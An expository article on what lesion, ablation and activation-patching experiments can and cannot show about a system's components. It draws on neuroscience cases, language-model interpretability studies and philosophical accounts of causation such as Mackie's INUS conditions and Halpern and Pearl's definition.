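# What lesion, ablation and activation evidence can and cannot show about the parts of a system

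## What do lesion, ablation and activation studies measure?

Researchers use lesion, ablation and activation studies to find out what a part of a complicated system does. In a lesion study, they look at what a person or animal can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. In an ablation study, they cancel the output of part of an artificial neural network and measure how the network's answers change. In an activation study, they leave the system alone and record which parts become more or less active as its behaviour changes. Neuroscientists have mapped the brain with lesions and recordings. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain the computations inside neural networks, now apply the same reasoning to language models.

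A central heating system can illustrate the basic terms. A component is any part that a researcher can single out and change, such as the temperature sensor in the hall. A behaviour is whatever the researcher measures about the whole system, such as whether the hall stays at 20 degrees. In brain research, a lesion damages or silences a component, permanently or temporarily, much like cutting the cable to the heating pump or switching the pump off for an hour. Ablation is the counterpart in an artificial network. Researchers overwrite a component's output with a value meant to remove its contribution, as an engineer might disconnect the hall sensor and feed the controller a fixed number. That number could be zero, the sensor's average reading or its reading on some unrelated day. These options correspond to zero, mean and resample ablation, and the choice between them can change the result.

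Activation patching also overwrites an output, but with a value chosen for the experiment. The engineer records the sensor's reading on a January morning and plays it into the controller in July. If the boiler fires, the sensor's reading affects the boiler. Covariation can be observed without intervening. For example, anyone can see that a lamp on the boiler glows whenever the radiators warm up.

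Lesions, ablations and patches measure the difference between altered and unaltered versions of a system, while recordings measure an association within a single intact system.

### From neurology to artificial networks

The lesion method came first. Paul Broca in 1861 and Carl Wernicke in 1874 described patients who had lost particular language abilities after damage to particular places in the brain. In the twentieth century, Brenda Milner and colleagues studied H.M., a patient who could barely form new memories after a surgeon removed parts of his temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. They concluded that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring memories. As Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) describe the method in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, the researcher observes a dysfunction and infers a function. Neurologists also learned to look for double dissociations,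 pairs of lesions in which each impairs an ability that the other spares. More recently, neuroscientists have briefly silenced healthy tissue with drugs or with magnetic pulses through the skull.

Researchers who modelled the mind with small artificial networks adopted the method. Some disabled units at random and found that performance declined gradually, as it tends to in damaged brains. Millière and Buckner (2024) trace this result to the 1980s in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a network they had built to model reading, and it made errors like those of people with deep dyslexia, who may replace a word with another of related meaning.

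Researchers now do the same with general-purpose language models. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set portions of the weights of five small models to zero and scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They found every symptom on their list, but in proportions largely unlike those of human patients. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) gave a perturbed model the same naming and sentence-completion tests as stroke patients. They used the model's errors to predict where a patient with such errors would have brain damage, and in 67% of the picture-naming conditions the prediction matched real patients better than chance. The two findings are compatible because a match can be better than chance without being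 close.

One large advantage of experimenting on a network is that researchers can restore the original file exactly, check that it gives the same outputs as before, and remove something else. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables "with perfect precision and accuracy". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, took a group of 12 neurons in a language model and tested all 4,096 of its subsets, which nobody could do in a brain. A stroke happens once, in a place nobody chose, and researchers often know little about the patient's abilities beforehand. The surviving tissue then adapts. Even a drug that wears off gives an animal time to adjust.

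### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. As the list passes through the network's layers, each component takes its input from the list and adds its output to it. Researchers call this changing list the residual stream.

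Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) add to each token's stream. An attention head brings information from one token's stream into another's. In "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, one kind of head matches the second "cat" to the first, picks up the word that followed the first and makes "sat" more likely to come next. An MLP works on one token's stream at a time. It computes many intermediate numbers from the stream, and each determines how much of one fixed pattern the MLP adds. Each number is the activation of one MLP neuron. The simplest ablation, which *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses, sets the activations of the chosen neurons to zero and leaves the others as they were.

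At the end, the network converts the stream at the last token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. Researchers often follow just two of them. After "The capital of France is", the margin between the right answer and a rival is

margin = logit("Paris") − logit("Berlin").

The margin is positive when Paris leads and negative when Berlin leads. The effect of an ablation is the intact margin minus the margin after ablation, and Yavuz reports it as a share of the intact margin. A share of 0.27 means that Paris has lost 27% of its lead, and a share above 1 means that Berlin now leads. The margin can therefore reveal damage even when the printed answer stays the same.

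Since the components add their outputs together, the margin also splits exactly into their direct contributions. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the sum as

margin = (w·e + Σ w·aᵢ + Σ w·mₗ) / ρ,

where e is the token's initial list of numbers, aᵢ the output of attention head i, mₗ the output of the MLP in layer l, ρ the overall size of the final stream and w the direction in the stream that separates the two answers. In the paper's example, attention in layers 30 to 35 contributed +0.66, attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLPs pulled the other way with −0.11. This bookkeeping credits whichever component wrote a number last. Heads earlier in that network collected the information behind the answer while writing little of the answer themselves. A component's term in the sum can thus differ from the effect of ablating it, because an ablation also changes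 the input to everything downstream.

Activation patching takes three runs, which Millière and Buckner illustrate with capital cities. Researchers first run the network on "The capital of France is" and store its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", and it answers "Berlin". Finally, they repeat the Germany run but overwrite one component's activation with the stored value from the France run. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Berlin", that component held information that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer. Repeating this for many components maps where the network holds such information.

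### Two standard inferences

If removing a component makes a behaviour fail, researchers often conclude that the component is necessary for that behaviour. If a component is active whenever the behaviour occurs, they often conclude that it produces the behaviour.

Fridriksson and colleagues argue that activation measures indicate which regions take part in a task, whereas lesions reveal what is "truly necessary". *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) tells a comic story about a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She selects the few with a specific fault in their video output and finds that the damage overlaps at the video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, but she still cannot explain how a computer produces a picture.

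The second inference starts from observations such as activity in the amygdala during fear, or in the hippocampus during memorising. According to *Methodological Problems on the Way to Integrative Human Neuroscience* (2016), some researchers take a strong correlation of this kind as a sign that the activity underlies the mental function. But even a strong correlation doesn't show what causes what. Genon and colleagues write that neuroscientists once hoped to combine the two methods, using lesions to identify the necessary areas and activation to identify the sufficient ones. The function would then be located where the two overlapped. Neuroscientists gave up this hope when it became clear that different brain systems can achieve the same result.

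In logic, X is necessary for Y if Y never occurs without X, and sufficient for Y if X guarantees Y. Grace Lindsay uses the example of a bachelor in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*. Being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor but not sufficient, since a bachelor must also be an adult man.

Biologists use "necessary" and "sufficient" to describe the results of experiments. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, define a gene as necessary for a process if disabling the gene prevents the process, and as sufficient if boosting the gene brings the process about in excess, or where or when it would not normally happen. A part can pass either test and fail the other. For example, petrol is necessary for a petrol car to run, but filling the tank does not set the car moving.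 A push down a hill is sufficient to set it moving but not necessary, because cars can usually move without one.

Anderson and Sternberg were replying to Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), who argued in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary* that neuroscientists misapply the phrase and should speak of "indispensable" and "inducing" parts instead. Much of this dispute is about vocabulary, but a more useful point is that claims of necessity and sufficiency both depend on conditions. Lindsay notes that a brainstem structure may count as "sufficient" for a mouse's cries although the mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords. Similarly, an experiment supports necessity only under the conditions tested.

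Often the evidence shows only that a component matters, not that it is necessary. A component matters for a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour by some amount under at least one tested condition. For example, removing one of eight radiators may make a house a degree cooler, but the house still has heating. Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, while it answered two-option questions about capital cities. The right answer's lead over the wrong one fell by 27%, whereas removing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The selected neurons therefore matter, but the result doesn't show that they are necessary for choosing the right answer, because the model still favoured that answer without them.

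### Four combinations of evidence

Covariation is an unreliable guide to what a system needs. Some parts track a behaviour but can be removed without harming it, and removing other parts harms a behaviour they don't track, so all four cells below are occupied.

| | Removal harms the behaviour | Removal does no measurable harm |
|---|---|---|
| Activity covaries with the behaviour | Motion-sensitive area MT, when a monkey judges motion in the region its neurons cover | Area LIP, in the same task |
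| Activity does not covary with the behaviour | Four huge, nearly constant activations in the language model LLaMA2-7B | The same MT neurons, when the motion appears elsewhere |

The brain examples come from *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016). Monkeys judged which way a pattern was moving and answered with an eye movement. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to visual motion, while the activity of neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) rises or falls as evidence for a choice builds up. The team calculated how well each neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.54 in MT, a weak but reliable link, and 0.70 in LIP. Silencing MT with a drug cut the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5%,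 while silencing LIP the same way cut it by 3.7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change.

The LIP result is open to dispute. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* (2022) reports that silencing this brain area did impair monkeys' decisions, and that the animals then compensated.

MT also fills the last cell of the table. Each MT neuron responds to motion in only one patch of the visual field. When Katz and colleagues moved the pattern out of the patch that the silenced neurons covered, the monkeys' performance recovered. The silenced neurons would have had little to respond to in the new location. A component's place in the table therefore depends on the task. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (2017) makes the same point about brain areas that seem to play no part in a behaviour, calling each dispensable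 "given a defined set of conditions".

A researcher who searches for activity that changes with the answer will miss a part that matters but whose activity doesn't change with the answer. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found up to four activations like this in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B. The largest is around 2,500, compared with a typical value of 0.2, and it stays nearly the same from one text to the next. Setting these activations to zero lowered the model's average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while doing the same to an equal number of ordinary activations caused no drop.

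## If removing a component harms a behaviour, is the component necessary for it?

A lesion or ablation that harms a behaviour shows that the behaviour depended on the component in the situation tested, but not that the component is necessary. A component is necessary only if the behaviour cannot occur without it in any situation the claim covers. A single case in which the behaviour survives the removal is enough to refute a claim of necessity. Observing that the behaviour fails in one experiment can't establish the claim, because the behaviour might have survived on a different input, with the other parts in a different state, some weeks later, or by a less strict measure of success.

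### Three components and a threshold

Suppose a system has three components, a, b and c, which add 3, 2 and 2 to a total. The system gives the right answer if the total reaches 3.5. With all three components in place, the total is 7, which is 3.5 above the threshold.

Removing a leaves a total of 4 and a margin of 0.5. Removing b or c leaves a total of 5 and a margin of 1.5. Each component matters because removing it lowers the margin, but none is necessary because the system still produces the answer without it. Removing any two leaves a total of 2 or 3, which is too low to produce the answer.

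If the threshold rises to 4.5, a becomes necessary, because the total without it is only 4. Without b, or without c, the total is 5, so the system still works. Component a still adds 3, and a researcher who studied it on its own would find no difference.

When contributions simply add up like this, a component is necessary exactly when it contributes more than the intact margin:

v > T − θ

Here v is the component's contribution, T the intact total and θ the threshold. The table applies the rule to four thresholds.

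| Threshold | Intact margin | Smallest sets that reach the threshold | Necessary components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4.5 | a alone; b with c | none |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | a with b; a with c; b with c | none |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | a with b; a with c | a |
| 5.5 | 1.5 | a with b and c | a, b and c |

In a language model, the score of the rival answer acts as the threshold. If a change in the prompt raises the score of "Berlin", the lead of "Paris" shrinks, and a previously unnecessary component may become necessary even though it still adds the same amount to the score of "Paris".

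### Inputs, other parts, time and the bar for failure

Changing the other conditions, such as the inputs, can just as easily change which components are necessary. If a different question led a to add only 1, the intact total would be 5. The system would then still reach the original threshold of 3.5 without a, but not without b or without c. Katz and colleagues found a similar dependence on inputs in monkeys. Silencing MT neurons impaired the monkeys' performance only when the motion appeared in the part of the visual field that those neurons covered.

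Whether a part is necessary also depends on the state of the other parts. Suppose b has already failed. At a threshold of 3.5, removing a now leaves only the 2 from c, so a is necessary in the damaged system, though it was not in the healthy one. Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, describe what they call a paradoxical lesion, where damage to region X causes a symptom but damage to X and Y together does not. This can't happen in a system whose parts only add support, but it can if Y was suppressing something that could have taken over from X. A researcher who had seen only patients with damage to X alone would have wrongly called X necessary. People may also rely on different sets of regions for the same ability before any injury, so the same stroke can take the ability from one person and not another.

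Whether a component seems necessary can depend on when the behaviour is tested, because brains adapt. Suppose the threshold is 4.5 and a surgeon removes a. The total falls to 4 and the answer fails. If b then grows from 2 to 3 over the following weeks, the total reaches 5 and the answer returns. Seghier and Price ask whether a region should still be called "necessary" if the symptoms last only until the surviving circuitry adapts. In their hypothetical example, three patients have similar damage to the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region at the front of the brain associated with speech. Two have the symptom at the first test, but only one has it at the second. Delay can also hide a contribution. Anderson and Sternberg point out that rapid, reversible silencing sometimes reveals effects that lesions of the same structure do not, because an animal takes days or weeks to recover from surgery.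 An artificial network with fixed weights does not relearn after an ablation, so timing matters much less there unless researchers keep training it.

The last condition is what counts as failure, as the shifting threshold showed. Seghier and Price note that a link between a lesion and a symptom may appear at one level of severity but not at another. An accurate claim of necessity therefore has to state its conditions. In the example, component a is necessary for the answer to this question, immediately after removal, with b and c intact, if a total below 4.5 counts as failure.

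### Mackie's house fire

In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) imagined investigators who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire if there had been no flammable material nearby or if there had been a good sprinkler overhead.

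Mackie's solution was to look at the whole set of conditions. The short circuit, the inflammable material and the absence of a sprinkler were together sufficient. Within that set the short circuit was indispensable, since the rest of the set would not have started a fire by itself. But the set as a whole was unnecessary, because other sets would also have burned the house. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. More formally, A is an INUS condition of a result P if P occurs exactly when

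(A and X) or Y

is true, for some X and Y, and neither A nor X is sufficient for P by itself. X stands for the rest of A's set and Y for all the other sufficient sets.

At a threshold of 3.5, the three-component system gives its answer exactly when at least two of its components (a, b and c) are present. Component a is not sufficient alone, because it adds only 3. Components a and b are sufficient together, and a is a necessary part of that pair because b adds only 2. But the pair is not necessary, because either of the other pairs would also produce the answer. Component a is therefore an INUS condition of the answer (an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition). The same reasoning applies to b and c.

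At 4.5 the formula reduces to (a and b) or (a and c). Since a is now in every sufficient set, it is necessary as well as being an INUS condition, which Mackie's definition allows. In his cricket example, an injured wicket-keeper who is also a good batsman cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either mishap alone would have lost the match, so neither was necessary for the defeat, but the injury was, because it led to both.

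It is easy to read too much into the word "necessary" in "INUS". Mackie adds that a part can be non-redundant in its set and still be replaceable. At 3.5, dropping a from the pair of a and b loses the answer, but c could take a's place.

If the behaviour occurs in the intact system and fails when a researcher removes only A, then the remaining conditions are sufficient with A but not without it. That makes A "at least an INUS condition", Mackie's phrase for a condition that may also be something stronger. The ablation doesn't show whether the behaviour could have occurred by a route that was unavailable that day, which is a question about Y. A component can also be an INUS condition even if removing it alone doesn't stop the behaviour. At 3.5, removing a alone doesn't stop the answer, because b and c already form a sufficient pair, but a is still an INUS condition.

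Mackie also noticed that a causal question needs a background, which he called the causal field. The virus is part of the answer to "What causes influenza?" if the question is why some people get it and others don't. But if the question is why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill, the virus is part of the field and cannot be the answer. Experimenters choose a field when they decide which prompts to use and which components to leave intact, so a component that is necessary throughout a narrow field may be dispensable in parts of a wider one.

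### The dispute over "necessary and sufficient"

Nature's *The phrase ‘necessary and sufficient’ blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018), an editorial about the Yoshiharas' proposal, reports that the phrase appears in about 3,500 scientific papers a year. One of its examples is *eyeless*, a gene that fruit flies need to develop a retina. Other genes are also needed, so *eyeless* is not logically sufficient, although biologists often describe it as necessary and sufficient for the retina.

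The Yoshiharas believe that this habit has done some damage. By the agreed definition, a command neuron is necessary and sufficient to start a behaviour. The Mauthner cell, which drives a fast escape reflex in fish and amphibians, did not meet that definition. The blogger Neurocritic (2018), in *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons*, reports that the Yoshiharas count only three neurons that meet the strict criteria, one each in the lobster, the sea slug *Aplysia* and the fruit fly. The Yoshiharas argue that having so few examples led biologists to doubt that command neurons exist. They offer "indispensable and inducing" as a replacement phrase, but ultimately recommend that researchers state the limits of each experiment in full and stop relying on short phrases.

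That last recommendation is better than the new vocabulary. "Inducing" is better than "sufficient", which suggests that nothing else has to be in place. But "indispensable" means the same as "necessary" and leaves the same conditions unstated. Anderson and Sternberg make much the same complaint, and compare replacing the words to sending scientists to a thesaurus.

Grace Lindsay's objection in The Transmitter goes beyond wording. A complex behaviour requires many circumstances that are jointly sufficient, and neuroscientists almost never know the full set. Neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond, may differ between experiments without anyone measuring them. A small change to the set-up of a social behaviour test could put one brain region into a different state and so change whether another region appears necessary. Lindsay thinks conclusions shouldn't be so sensitive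 to small changes in procedure. She would keep the lesion experiments but use them to build a model of the whole process, including how it can change. Gomez-Marin (2016), in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, likewise criticises neuroscience for treating claims of necessity and sufficiency as its standard of explanation.

Anderson and Sternberg defend "necessary" and "sufficient" as biologists' shorthand for what happens when an experimenter disables or boosts a part. No biologist who calls a gene sufficient means that it would work alone in a test tube. The shorthand is safest in simple circuits. In the roundworm *C. elegans* and in fly larvae, researchers can manipulate single neurons, so they can run both tests on the same cell. Lindsay grants that some of the earliest claims concerned invertebrate circuits only a synapse or two away from a very simple behaviour. With so few routes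 from a neuron to a movement, an experimenter can realistically hope to check them all, and "necessary" then means nearly what it means in logic.

A claim of necessity has to specify whether it covers individual neurons or the whole population. A single pair of neurons controls feeding in the fruit fly. Anderson and Sternberg concede that activating one of the two might be enough to start a meal, while preventing a meal might require silencing both. The pair would then be necessary, though neither neuron would be on its own. In a larger population, the neurons that can start a behaviour may differ from those it depends on, so Anderson and Sternberg suggest the wording "necessary and also sufficient, as a population".

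A part can be important to a behaviour without being necessary for it. Researchers had argued in several studies that the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, is not necessary for retrieving memories. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* notes that activating the dentate gyrus can be sufficient for retrieval, which researchers might never have discovered if they had relied on those studies alone.

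### Can a lesion ever show necessity?

The neurobiologist Paul Grobstein argued in 1990 that lesions can prove a circuit "adequate to support a behavior but not that it is necessary". Seghier and Price trace his argument to observations by Karl Lashley, who found that animals often regain a lost behaviour when an experimenter changes the input or the context, or even makes a second lesion. These animals must still have had circuitry that could produce the behaviour, so the first lesion had only suppressed it. If an animal behaves normally after a lesion, the surviving circuit is evidently adequate. If the behaviour stops, the missing circuit may have been necessary, or its loss may have disturbed an adequate circuit somewhere else.

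Seghier and Price accept this where the effect of damage varies with time, context or person, but add that researchers can sometimes infer necessity where it doesn't vary. For example, small lesions to the brainstem, or to the tract that carries movement commands down the spinal cord, may leave a lasting impairment. Most other lasting impairments follow very large lesions, which make it hard to tell which part of the damage was responsible. This reply seems right, because a failure that persists and recurs across patients tests more of the conditions on which necessity depends than a single failure does. The conclusion still covers only the range of patients and times that somebody has examined. Seghier and Price prefer to call a region "critical", by which they mean only that damaging it affects processing in a way that might cause symptoms at some point.

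They also distinguish between damage being sufficient for a symptom and being necessary for it. If a region is necessary for a function, damaging it is sufficient to cause the symptom, but other damage may cause the same symptom. Speech depends on several regions working together, so damage outside Broca's area can also produce Broca's aphasia, a difficulty in producing speech. After Broca's discovery, some researchers wrongly assumed that anyone with this aphasia must have damage to Broca's area. The same distinction applies to the three-component system at a threshold of 4.5. Component a is necessary, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that a is missing, because removing b and c would also cause one.

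### Eighteen neurons and the Lion King

Yavuz describes a demonstration that the interpretability company Goodfire published in 2026. The language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the film *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. Goodfire found 18 neurons related to the film by using an attribution graph, a map of which parts of a network influence which others on a given prompt. When Goodfire removed these neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

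The group clearly matters for that answer. But the demonstration doesn't show whether the effect required removing all 18 neurons, or whether removing a quite different group would have had the same effect. Goodfire's public account also doesn't explain how the neurons were removed or why 18 were chosen. Yavuz could not fit the 32-billion-parameter model into memory, so he looked for the same kind of effect in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

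Yavuz wrote 20 questions that take two steps to answer, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives a bridge, Simba, and the second gives the answer, Scar. The models got nearly all the separate facts right but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge. For each model, he kept the questions it answered correctly and with a clear enough margin, which left 10 or 11.

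For each question, he selected 12 MLP neurons. Six were the ones whose individual patching had the largest measured effect, and the other six ranked next in an estimate that takes less compute. At the last token, he patched all 12 from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the run on the full question. He counted the answer as flipped if the bridge then scored higher than the correct answer. He repeated the patch for all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

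| Model | Questions tested | Patching all 12 neurons flips the answer | Smallest flipping subset: range (median) | Two disjoint subsets each flip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1–6 neurons (4) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1–8 neurons (2) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1–7 neurons (2) | 7 of 8 |

Patching the 12 selected neurons flipped the answer in 28 of the 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did. None of the 28 flips required all 12 selected neurons, and in eight cases a single neuron was enough. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer.

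The arithmetic of the three-component example fits these results fairly well. The neurons' effects nearly added up, although the combined effect of a typical subset was somewhat smaller than the sum of its members' separate effects. The intact margin also seemed to matter. Disjoint flipping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. This pattern is only suggestive, because Yavuz chose the dividing line after looking at some of the results, and the questions with large margins may differ in other ways. In the other nine high-margin cases, any two flipping subsets shared at least one neuron, but there need not be a neuron that belonged to all of them. For example, at a threshold of 3.5, removing any two of a, b and c destroys the answer, and any two of those pairs overlap, but no component is in all three pairs.

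Yavuz asked how many neurons he had to patch to make the model say "Simba", so "necessary" here means necessary for changing the answer. That is different from asking which neurons the model needs in order to say "Scar". Two disjoint subsets that each flip the answer are closer to the opposite of redundancy, because if they were redundant, the answer would survive interference with either one. Similarly, with a threshold of 4.5, removing either a alone or b and c together breaks the answer.

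Patching adds information as well as removing it. It raised the bridge's score by a median of 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7, so the flip came partly from new support for "Simba". Part of the effect was also general disruption, since activations copied from an unrelated two-step question still removed between 85% and 92% of the typical margin.

A separate test bears more directly on the model's normal answer. For each question, Yavuz chose another 12 neurons, this time by how much damage zero ablation did, and set them all to zero. Qwen3-1.7B still answered three of its 11 questions correctly, so the group was not necessary for those three. Its answer changed on the other eight, which shows that the model depended on the group when the replacement value was zero. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from another two-step question typically lowered this model's margin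 about as much, so the damage was not specific to zero.

The groups were also specific to their own questions. Yavuz patched the neurons chosen for one question while the model answered a second, using activations from the second question's own first step. This typically reduced the margin by 9% to 18%. Patching the same neurons on their original questions had typically moved it by 152% to 189%, more than enough to flip the answer.

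## If removing a component changes nothing, was it doing nothing?

A component may have been helping to produce a behaviour even if the behaviour survives without it. Something else may have taken its place, or the removal may also have eliminated something that was working against the behaviour.

### Rocks, bottles and a boulder

Philosophers of causation have long collected cases in which removing a real cause does not change the outcome. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies three of these cases to neural networks.

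Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it.

Suzy's rock → bottle breaks ← Billy's rock

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone is enough to break it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The bottle still breaks if either rock is taken away, so an investigator who removed one rock at a time would conclude that neither had anything to do with it.

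Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives slightly earlier. It breaks the bottle, and Billy's rock flies through the space where the bottle used to be.

Suzy's rock → bottle breaks, and Billy's rock hits nothing

no rock from Suzy → Billy's rock hits → bottle breaks

This is pre-emption. Suzy's rock does all the work while Billy's is in reserve, yet the bottle breaks whichever one the investigator removes.

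The last case, from the philosopher Ned Hall, has a different structure. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and lives.

boulder rolls → hiker ducks → hiker lives

boulder rolls → hiker is in danger

A hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling toward him, and he survives because he ducks. He would also have survived if the boulder had never moved, because he would have been in no danger and would not have ducked. Dependence is therefore not always transitive, since C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A.

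All three patterns could mislead someone who ablates a network one component at a time. Overdetermination can arise when a component's output levels off. Suppose neuron B outputs 0.02 when neither of two earlier neurons is active, 0.98 when one is active and 1.00 when both are. If both are active, ablating either one lowers B's output by only 0.02, but ablating both lowers it by 0.98. Mueller recommends also testing the effect of activating an inactive component. In this example, switching on one earlier neuron while both are off would raise B's output from 0.02 to 0.98.

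It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Developers can remove many of a network's weights with little loss of performance, so redundancy must be common. But as of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Contributions usually add up, so each component measurably affects the margin between possible answers, even if the model's answer stays the same.

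Mueller thinks there is better evidence for pre-emption, and expects single ablations to find the primary component but miss its reserve. That is true only if the reserve compensates partially, because a reserve that compensated fully would hide the primary component too.

To study the boulder pattern, Mueller reexamined Pythia 70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists. Earlier researchers had traced this ability to a feature (a direction in the network's activity that seems to stand for one concept) that promotes the next item in a sequence. Their diagram showed nothing leading into this feature because they had searched only for components that affected the final answer. Mueller searched instead for components that affected the feature, and found a chain from detectors of particular numbers, to detectors of number sequences in any order, to detectors of increasing sequences.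 A component can have a large effect on the next step even if its effect on the output is too small to notice.

### Testing one thing while holding others fixed

In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl first published a definition of causation that deals with these cases. Roughly, C caused E if both happened and there is at least one way of fixing the values of other variables, which they call a contingency, under which changing C changes E. The definition also excludes superfluous parts of C.

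In the pre-emption case, the contingency is that Billy's rock doesn't hit the bottle. That is what actually happened, so an investigator can hold it fixed and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle breaks with or without it as long as Suzy's rock hits.

Versions of the definition differ on overdetermination. The 2001 and 2005 versions, by Halpern and Pearl, allow an investigator to consider situations that did not occur, with some restrictions. If Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would depend on Suzy's throw, and vice versa, so each throw is a cause. Halpern's 2015 revision allows variables to be fixed only at their actual values. Since Billy did throw, Suzy's throw makes no difference by itself. The two throws together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

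The boulder is a cause of the hiker's ducking, but it is not a cause of his survival in any version, because removing a boulder can't kill him whatever else is held fixed. To learn what the boulder does, an investigator should therefore measure the ducking, just as Mueller measured the feature and not the answer.

Researchers do the same thing in a network when they freeze later components during an ablation. They record what the later components output in the intact model, then ablate an earlier component and force the later ones to repeat their recorded outputs, so that they cannot respond to the loss. As in the 2015 definition, everything frozen has its actual value. Freezing shows how much the ablated component was contributing while the others behaved normally. To test whether a suspected substitute could have replaced it, researchers can ablate the substitute as well, which is like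 supposing that Billy never threw.

### Degeneracy in the brain

Neuroscientists use the term degeneracy for cases where structurally different systems can do the same job. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, give the example of lifting a cup, which a person can do with either hand. Losing the use of one hand does not take away the ability. They distinguish this from redundancy, which for them means inefficiency, such as using both hands when one would do. (Many other researchers use "redundancy" for any kind of spare capacity.)

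Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, argue that neither lesion studies nor brain scans can reveal degenerate systems alone. If a healthy person activates two systems during a task, a scan shows both, but it can't show that either would have been enough. If a patient has lost one of them, the other may support normal performance, and the lost system then looks irrelevant. Price and Friston conclude that researchers need to alternate between lesion studies and scans, including scans of people with brain damage.

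In one round, scans of healthy people might show that regions P and Q are both active during a task. Patients who have lost P can still perform the task, so P is not necessary. Scans show activity in Q while these patients succeed, so Q may be sufficient without P. Researchers then look for patients who have lost both regions. If these patients fail, while patients who have lost only Q succeed, P and Q are probably degenerate. The double lesion then does more harm than the two single lesions added together, an effect that Sajid and colleagues call superadditive.

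People can read a familiar word aloud by recognising it whole or by converting its spelling into sounds, and *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function* notes that a reader's preference depends partly on how they were taught. Many researchers considered the left ventral occipito-temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, essential for skilled reading because it processes a word's letters in parallel. In *Reading without the left ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, Seghier, Neufeld and colleagues (2012) studied a stroke patient with extensive damage there who had regained the ability to read many words aloud, although longer words remained harder. They identified an alternative pathway through the left superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, and then found the same pathway in normal readers, so the patient probably did not have to build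 it from nothing. The patient's difficulty with longer words suggests that this pathway was not a perfect substitute.

*Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004) adds that the spare system may be active all along, much as in overdetermination, or latent until needed, as in pre-emption. Degeneracy also covers differences between people, each of whom may rely on only one of the possible systems.

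### Self-repair in language models

The best-studied example in a language model involves sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, does this. Some early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where three "name-mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it into the output.

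Wang and colleagues then ablated the name-movers by replacing their outputs with averages, and the model still preferred "Mary". Eight other heads, which the team called backup name-movers, had contributed little before but now did much of the copying. The team had also found "negative" name-movers, which reduce the model's preference for the correct name, and these reduced it less after the ablation.

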